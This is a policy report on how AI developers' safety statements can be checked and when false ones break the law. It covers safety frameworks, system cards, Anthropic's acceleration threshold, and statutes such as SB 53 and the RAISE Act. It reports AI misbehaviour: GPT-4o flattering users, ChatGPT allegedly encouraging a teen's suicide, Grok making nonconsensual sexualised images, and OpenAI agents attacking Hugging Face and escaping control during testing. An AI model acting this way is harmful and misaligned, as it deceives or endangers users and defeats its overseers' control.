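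Ordinary businesses face a milder version of the problem. Anthropic may suspend a customer's access if it reasonably believes that serving that customer would materially increase Anthropic's own costs, and it accepts no liability for the consequences of the suspension. A company that couldn't operate for a week without Claude should have a second supplier ready.

### Three promises to users

Users have no negotiated contract or portal of reports. They mostly learn about safety problems from the news and about remedies from company posts. Three controversies show how much the value of these posts depends on whether outsiders can try the product themselves.

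| Controversy | What the company promised | What changed | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT update, April 2025 | To treat bad behavior as a reason to block a launch | OpenAI withdrew the update and began publishing flattery scores | Anyone, for the product; only OpenAI, for launch decisions |
| Teenagers' safety on ChatGPT, from August 2025 | Parental controls and better handling of distress | The controls appeared within about five weeks | Parents, for the controls; mostly OpenAI, for the rest |
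| Sexualized Grok images, January 2026 | To stop edits that put real people in revealing clothing | Fewer such images in public posts | Anyone, within the law |

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In a post on May 2, it admitted that some of its expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, that it had no specific test for flattery before launch, and that it had gone ahead because users in trials liked the model. The admission was unusually useful because OpenAI identified both a decision and the evidence it had overruled. It reported flattery tests in the system card for GPT-5 that August, and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Outsiders can test any new model for flattery, but OpenAI's more important promise was to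 hold back a launch if a few testers were uneasy, and outsiders can't see whether it has since done so.

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. That day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It has denied responsibility in court. OpenAI launched parental controls on September 29, but a Washington Post columnist got round them in minutes by logging out and opening a new account, which shows that promises about a public product can be easy to test. In October, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI wrote and scored the test itself, and the model still failed to give the desired response in about one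 in eleven of those conversations. In January 2026, OpenAI began using a system that estimates whether a user is under 18.

Around the new year of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to edit photographs of real people, including some children, so that they appeared undressed. X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, then announced on January 14 that it had blocked such edits for everyone. Reuters reporters tested this claim and reported in early February that Grok's public account on X was producing far fewer of the images. They also found that the chatbot still made them on request, even when told that the person in the photograph had not agreed. By then, the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission had opened investigations.

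Reporters could easily check X's announcement, and within weeks they showed that it was at best incomplete. But they could test only with pictures of consenting adults. In most countries, only a few authorized bodies may lawfully try to make sexual images of children, so the public would find it hardest to verify that part of the promise, which was the most serious.

### Whether people believe it

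Surveys suggest that most Americans don't trust companies with AI. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59% had little or none, as did 55% of the 1,013 AI experts in a companion survey. Gallup and Bentley University asked a similar question about businesses in general and found that the share of Americans who trusted them at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. The Reuters/Ipsos poll from the month of the Accord came after the summer's accidents and used a different question, so the three surveys can't be combined to show a trend. None of them shows whether companies' statements affected people's trust.

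A well-known experiment from outside AI fits these cases closely. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), people judged a job candidate, an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them on purpose. Denials did worse than apologies, however, if evidence of guilt came out afterwards.

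People may judge a large company differently from a job applicant, so this is only suggestive. If it does apply to companies, a developer gains by presenting an accident as a mistake in its settings and apologizing for it, whether or not that was the real cause. It also takes a risk whenever it makes a claim to credit that someone else's records can disprove, as OpenAI did in its first post about the break-in.

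## Reading safety frameworks, system cards and risk reports

Developers often answer hard questions from lawmakers and customers by citing a safety document. These documents contain some of the best evidence developers publish, but each covers only part of the subject, so a company can quote one accurately when the answer belongs in another.

### How the three documents fit together

A safety framework sets the rule, a system card applies it to one model, and a risk report covers the company's models together. Suppose a framework requires stronger security for any model that could help a beginner make a nerve agent. The developer tests a new model's chemistry abilities, gives the results in the system card, and concludes that the model can't provide that help. The developer should use the risk report to cover what the card left out, such as a stronger model that only the developer's staff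 use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Readers can accept some claims and reject others. The report also lists limitations, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claude also reviewed the assessment, which may catch errors but is not an outside check, since Anthropic trained Claude.

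Anthropic made these reports part of its policy in February 2026. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, welcomed them in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* and hoped other companies would follow, but noted that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

### The frameworks compared

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each company wrote its own rules and can rewrite them.

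| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Thresholds | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "Critical" levels for severe threats, and "tracked" levels in some areas |
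| What follows | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Measures the company plans, and stricter ones it recommends to the whole industry | Security and other safeguards to suit the level |
| Who decides | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and a trust | Google's own governance bodies |
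| Internal-only models | Yes at Critical, and for some High capabilities if staff use the model on a large scale | Yes, if a model adds significantly to the risks already analyzed | Yes, for large-scale use in advanced AI research |
| Room to depart | May release a model despite the risk if a rival has released a similar one | Does not promise to follow its industry recommendations alone | Google judges which risks are acceptable |

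OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ mainly in when safeguards are required. The Decoder explains that a High model needs them before release, while a Critical model needs them during development. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that when version 2 came out, OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models. Fortune (2025) reported that the same update allowed OpenAI to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, OpenAI had ruled out releasing anything above medium risk.

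Anthropic also changed its policy because of competitors. It used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever anyone else did. Since February it has listed what it plans to do separately from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it says of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones will set the pace. That could well happen, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will stop. GovAI thought it better for a company to admit its limits than to keep promises it wouldn't follow, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

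Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. For example, if it has built or is about to build a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Outsiders can hardly check whether it keeps this promise, because the promise depends on Anthropic's opinion of its competitors' secret work. Both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must approve if Anthropic instead justifies going ahead mainly by comparing its risks with those of other developers.

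Google added its tracked levels in version 3.1. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, calls the update an improvement but says that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgment.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta and xAI among the 12 companies whose policies cover accountability and updates. It also lists Meta, but not xAI, among those that give conditions for halting development, say how often they will test, and commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. However, a precise rule can still be lenient. For example, xAI's August 2025 framework set the limit for dishonesty in one standard test at half of the answers.

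### Five steps for reading them

1. Check which version applied on the date in question, and what had changed. Anthropic (2026) posts its old versions with marked-up comparisons. Google DeepMind lists the dates of its versions, but it published the latest one without a press release. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets new laws, so a quotation from "OpenAI's framework" may come from either document. OpenAI also said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, so readers should check whether version 2 still applies.

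2. Find the sentence in which the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, then look for the evidence. The answer may be yes, no or "we can't tell". In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, the company wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. It then tightened security, which is the right response to that kind of doubt. It also helps to ask which test result would have changed the decision. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so its decisions depend heavily on judgment.

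3. Compare the date of the document with the date of the release. A system card that comes out a month late can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in its first month.

4. List what the company did not test. One way is to take the thresholds in the framework and cross off those for which the card reports a result. The reader should then check whether the company tested the version it released, with the same tools. Risk reports also have a cutoff. Anthropic's may describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, so a newer internal model could be missing. Safeguards can have gaps as well. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools.

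5. Look for redactions and the reasons for them. Anthropic promises to disclose each cut in a public risk report and to show the full text to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version misleads. But it warns that its reasons will often be very general. When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which at least told readers what kind of information was missing.

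### Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, to the public on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card until April 16. For those three weeks, the public could not read how the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. The first card was short, and a fuller one followed at the end of April. Google explained that the release was experimental and that it would publish the documents when the model became generally available.

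In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made at a summit in Seoul the year before. They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set deadlines for its safety reports and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

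Google replied that it had done the tests, which did not address the parliamentarians' main complaint about when it had published the results. It is less clear whether Google broke the Seoul commitments, because companies had promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks but had not agreed on a deadline. Even so, the "experimental" label is a poor excuse, because it does not make a dangerous model any safer.

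Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing a model card and a separate report on its tests under the Frontier Safety Framework when it launched the model in November 2025. Since then, California has legally required large developers to publish such documents promptly.

### Anthropic's November decision

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current models. This was the most important threshold decision of the year, but Anthropic announced it in an amendment to the filing for its planned sale of shares, which many safety researchers might never open. Two days later, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported finding no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on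 its policy page.

Version 3.4, the rule then in force, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first requires Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second, which Anthropic used, requires it to "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly owing much to automated research.

Anthropic uses "doubling" to mean making two years' normal progress in one year. In its example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, which together give a ninefold gain. Two such years give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a doubled rate would achieve that in one year. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Even greater acceleration must also seem likely if the trend continues.

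Anthropic had changed this definition in July to make clear that the threshold would not be met if progress were steady or slowing, even if AI were making it much faster than it would otherwise be. For example, if a chip shortage halved the pace of research and AI doubled it again, progress would look normal and the threshold would remain unmet, even though AI was responsible for half the progress. The change fits Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of runaway improvement, but a reader comparing decisions from June and November would need to know about it.

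The investor filings changed quickly:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | This had already happened; it might "imminently" meet the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| November 10 | It had met the threshold; the sentence about current models was gone |

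On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." This doesn't contradict the filing, because the card covers one model, while the filing is about the direction of the whole company. But someone who read only the card could have concluded that Anthropic was still below the threshold.

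A company has good reason to decide on the basis of expectations, because test scores reveal an acceleration only after researchers have done the work that caused it. If it waited for a measured doubling, it would strengthen its safeguards too late. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's decision. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing. The decision scores 2 on the earlier scale of 0 to 4 because only someone given access by Anthropic can examine its basis.

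Anthropic also had mixed motives for making the statement, which could invite regulation but also signals to investors that its technology is improving very fast. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, mentioned the sceptical view that such filings are partly promotion.

### What the policy required next

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop at this threshold. It lists five things the company will do:

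- It will fund ambitious security research to protect its models from the best-equipped attackers.
- It will log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including misconduct by staff or by models.
- It will test its models' behavior systematically, partly by examining their internal workings.
- Its own staff and tools will become better at finding ways around its safeguards than everyone in its bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for such discoveries.
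- It will publish risk reports on all of this, with at least one outside review.

Anthropic had already made progress on the fourth item. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marked a similar goal as complete on October 6, almost three months early. That goal covered only the filters against chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic judged the result itself. The policy's wording is broader, so finishing the goal doesn't prove that Anthropic has done everything on the list.

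The basis of the November decision also matters for two other duties in the policy. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed. It must also get a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Both duties depend on a particular model, and on November 10 Anthropic named none. It could therefore argue that neither duty had begun, although it also lists outside review among its plans. A legislative aide could settle this by asking Anthropic which model, if any, it now considers to have crossed the threshold, and when it decided this.

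Soon afterward, on November 18, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) attacked the pursuit of AI that can build its own successors. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

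That pause goes beyond what the policy requires at this threshold. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists the company's own steps under voluntary actions. Outsiders can easily see whether Anthropic releases a new model to the public. But a pause in general release does not by itself slow the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, which the threshold is about.

The written rule had not changed by then. IT之家 reported that Anthropic said in its November 2 filing that it was considering a revision to keep the development of frontier models under human control. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. The next scheduled check on the company's conduct is its next risk report. The policy requires one every three to six months, so the report after August's is due by the end of February 2027.

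### How OpenAI classified the July models

Outsiders know what Anthropic decided but have seen little of the evidence for it. They have a great deal of evidence about the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, but no clear decision.

Soon after the attack, some safety experts argued that it showed a Critical level of hacking ability. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* asked OpenAI whether it agreed and got no answer. On August 7, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed "previous models", including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High, and that Astra had played no part in the attack. This suggests that it had rated the July models High too, but OpenAI did not say so, and it gave no date for any of these assessments. In September, Representative Casar complained that OpenAI had not answered his question about the classification. The August statement was the closest OpenAI had come by then to publishing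 an answer.

The definition of Critical leaves room for argument. A model can qualify in either of two ways:

- It finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. One attack can't prove this, even though OpenAI's models did exploit an unknown flaw.
- It plans and carries out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. This is closer to what happened, since nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI could reply that the target wasn't well defended enough or that the methods weren't new.

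The answer matters because, at Critical, OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. A High rating requires no such halt. "Specified" is a weaker condition than it looks, because a company can specify a standard before meeting it.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra gives some idea of how it applies the rule. It paused Astra work that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let other Astra training continue. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. These steps were costly, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. But OpenAI did not mention the halt clause in either of its August posts, or explain whether these partial pauses satisfied it.

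## When a false or missing safety statement breaks the law

Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Before then, the developer risked little more than embarrassment. Most reassurances still carry little legal risk because they are too vague to prove false. The risk depends on what a statement is about, who relies on it and whether the law required the company to say anything.

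### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes their assessments of catastrophic risk and how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

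A system card can serve as the transparency report only if it comes out on time. Publishing one three weeks late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would probably break the law today. SB 53 exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but it would be hard to argue that this exemption covers an "experimental" product open to everyone.

SB 53 also bans some false reassurances. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't apply to statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely says that staff watch every dangerous test but never asked anyone whether they do, the statement was made in good faith but probably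 wasn't reasonable.

The ban is narrow because "catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The ban would therefore usually not cover a lie about how well a chatbot protects teenagers. OpenAI's misleading July sentence about who discovered the Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. California would have to show that detecting such attacks is part of managing catastrophic risk, which it seems to be, and that the error was material. OpenAI could still argue that it wrote the sentence honestly and reasonably.

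SB 53's rules on incident reporting have a similar gap. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Deception by a model can count without any injury, but only if the model uses it to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considered this a mistake. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the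 state to strengthen it after the attack. Anyone who relies on the 2025 text should check for amendments.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break SB 53 but face no fine under it. The good-faith exception covers only a developer's statements, so a large developer that breaks its own framework because it honestly misread it can still owe a penalty.

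The main weakness of SB 53 is that developers write the frameworks they must follow and can rewrite them. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It copies much of SB 53, including the ban on misleading statements and the good-faith exception. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), differs mainly in these respects:

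| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
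| Registration | None | Large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, or pay $1,000 a day |
| New duties by regulation | Very limited | The office may require further reports and publications |

New York's deadline is shorter, and it is also stricter about when the clock starts. The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the report until it has finished investigating. But New York uses almost the same definition of an incident as California, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face might not count there either.

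Neither act lets private citizens sue for penalties, and both exempt incident reports from public records requests. California must publish anonymized totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with these two.

### What developers tell the European Union

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

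Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed it in summer 2025. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. Their deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for some other serious harms. Officials must protect trade secrets in what they receive, and signatories have to publish summaries only where that helps manage the risks. A developer may therefore have told the AI Office much more than it has told the public, but outsiders can't check this.

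The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission can demand information, request access to a model to evaluate it and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Refusing an information request is itself punishable, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and so is supplying misleading information. A developer with annual turnover of $10 billion could therefore be fined up to $300 million for misleading the AI Office in reply to a formal request, though it would not face that fine merely for making the same false statement in a blog post.

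The European Commission's strongest powers come from *Article 93*, which lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also ask for safeguards if its own evaluation has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk. The AI Office may hold a formal dialogue with the developer first. If the developer offers commitments then, the Commission can make them legally binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

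So far, the AI Office has preferred informal talks about compliance, and says it may use its formal powers if talks are not enough. The Next Web reported in September that outsiders couldn't tell whether the office had used any of those powers.

### Deceiving customers

Laws against deception predate AI and apply to almost any product. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. For example, a developer that advertises a monitor as catching 99% of attacks should already have test results that support that figure.

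This rule can apply to promises that no law requires a company to make. A company doesn't break the law just by ignoring the White House Accord. But if it tells customers that it has hired an external auditor under the Accord when it hasn't, the FTC could treat that as deception.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It gets an order against the company, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach. It may also be reluctant to pursue AI companies. In December 2025 it canceled its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. That order was about fake reviews customers could write with the service, so the cancellation is only weak evidence of how the FTC would treat a false claim about safety.

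States have similar laws. The California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI explains that the state's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent business acts or practices" and is deliberately broad. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

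### Statements to investors

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and what it said about safety in the filing became a statement to investors. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can recover losses if the filing contained a materially false statement or left out a fact that investors needed. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the problem. Directors and banks can defend themselves by showing that they investigated carefully, but the company cannot. US law protects many forecasts by listed companies, but not forecasts in an initial public offering.

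Companies have more legal room when they state opinions than when they state facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. If a developer wrote that it believed its models were low-risk but left out that its own safety team had concluded the opposite, the word "believed" might not protect it.

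A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. The federal appeals court that covers California let investors' suits against Alphabet in 2021 and Facebook in 2023 go forward on allegations that the companies had done this. Anthropic had warned that it might notice faster research too late, and on November 2 it corrected the warning to say that this had happened. These rulings give companies a good reason to make such corrections, whether or not they prompted this one. Section 11 applies to the filing as it stands when it takes effect, so correcting the wording before then was also much safer.

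Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors can also sue over blog posts and interviews, but they must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can sue under this rule over half-truths but not pure omissions, so a company that says nothing at all about a risk is usually safe from these suits. A developer's most careful wording about a risk is therefore likely to be in its investor filings, where a false statement could cost it the most.

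### One sentence under six laws

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion writes, "We follow our safety framework." The framework requires an internal safety group to review every model before release, but in February the developer released one without that review. The table shows how much that statement could cost the developer. The figures are upper limits or illustrations, and courts often award less.

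| Law | Who could act | What they would have to show | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | The developer broke its framework, or made a materially false statement outside the good-faith exception | $2 million, if the court counts two violations |
| RAISE Act | New York's attorney general | The same | $4 million, if the court counts a first and a later violation |
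| EU AI Act | European Commission | The developer broke a duty under the Act, or misled the AI Office in reply to a formal request | $300 million |
| FTC Act | FTC | The sentence was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | An order at first, then fines for breaking it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | The sentence was likely to deceive the public | $250 million, if the court counts 100,000 customers |
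| Securities law | Investors and the federal securities regulator | The sentence was in the offering documents and was materially false | $500 million, if 100 million shares each lose $5 because of it |

The two American laws written for frontier AI carry the smallest fines. Together they could cost this developer $6 million, which it earns in about five hours. But they add a duty to publish the framework and follow it. Without the published text, a prosecutor would struggle to prove the sentence false under any of the other laws.

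The developer would probably dispute what its words meant. It might say that "follow" describes its general practice, or that the framework allowed exceptions. It could have avoided most of the legal risk by writing "We aim to follow our safety framework", and nearly all of it by writing that safety is at the heart of everything it does. Courts usually treat claims as vague as the last one as boasting that no reasonable person relies on.

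One fair objection to liability is that it makes companies write less, and more vaguely. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly address this by requiring companies to publish some documents and by protecting honest, reasonable mistakes in what they say. But developers still decide much of the detail, and they can make a framework harder to violate by including few firm promises.

### Complaints and lawsuits so far

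The first known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the coding model High for cybersecurity, and the group argued that models with this rating needed safeguards against deceiving people, hiding their abilities or sabotaging safety research.

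OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and pointed to a clarification in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model had both High cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

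OpenAI published this interpretation with the model, before the complaint, which counts in its favor. But the company admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and staff judgment. It also clarified the rule only when it had a model to release, which is a bad time for a company to decide what its own rule means. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

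In September, the Midas Project made a second complaint, about OpenAI's Astra models. It said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. This complaint should be easier to settle than the first, because anyone can check whether a document has been published. By early December, the attorney general had apparently brought no public case under SB 53 over either complaint.

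States have instead sued under older laws. On June 1, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT, alleging that they hid serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices and fraud, and that Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

California had stronger tools for finding out what happened at OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He also had a binding agreement with the company from its 2025 restructuring that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney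 general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites a Politico report.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as strictly controlled and constantly supervised. The complaint's first page cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta may have chosen these laws because they apply to ordinary deception and danger, and don't require him to prove anything about catastrophic risk.

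Bonta also says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Representative Casar asked OpenAI for this kind of number in August and didn't get it. Bonta says OpenAI still refuses to give details of every incident and has answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

No court has yet tested these allegations, and one of them doesn't match OpenAI's published account. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's August report credited its own staff, who were following up a separate alert. OpenAI responded to the suit by saying it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

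Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt further development. Private plaintiffs can't collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law and must show that they lost money or property themselves, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

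### Federal reviews that the public cannot read

In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to set up a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, a Lawfare analysis described the result as a licensing system in practice.

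The critics have a good argument, because a company that has seen a rival lose two products may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. The government might reply that it acted under existing export law and that most models went on sale without trouble. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't properly judge either argument.

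A developer may reassure customers by saying that the government examined a model before release. Even if that's true, customers could learn almost nothing from it, because they don't know what officials tested or what result would have stopped the release. They can at least ask which agency examined the model, when, and what the company changed afterward. If the company says it can't answer, customers should give the review little weight.

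### Attempts to override state law

On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act by itself. A court would have to strike them down, or Congress would have to override them.

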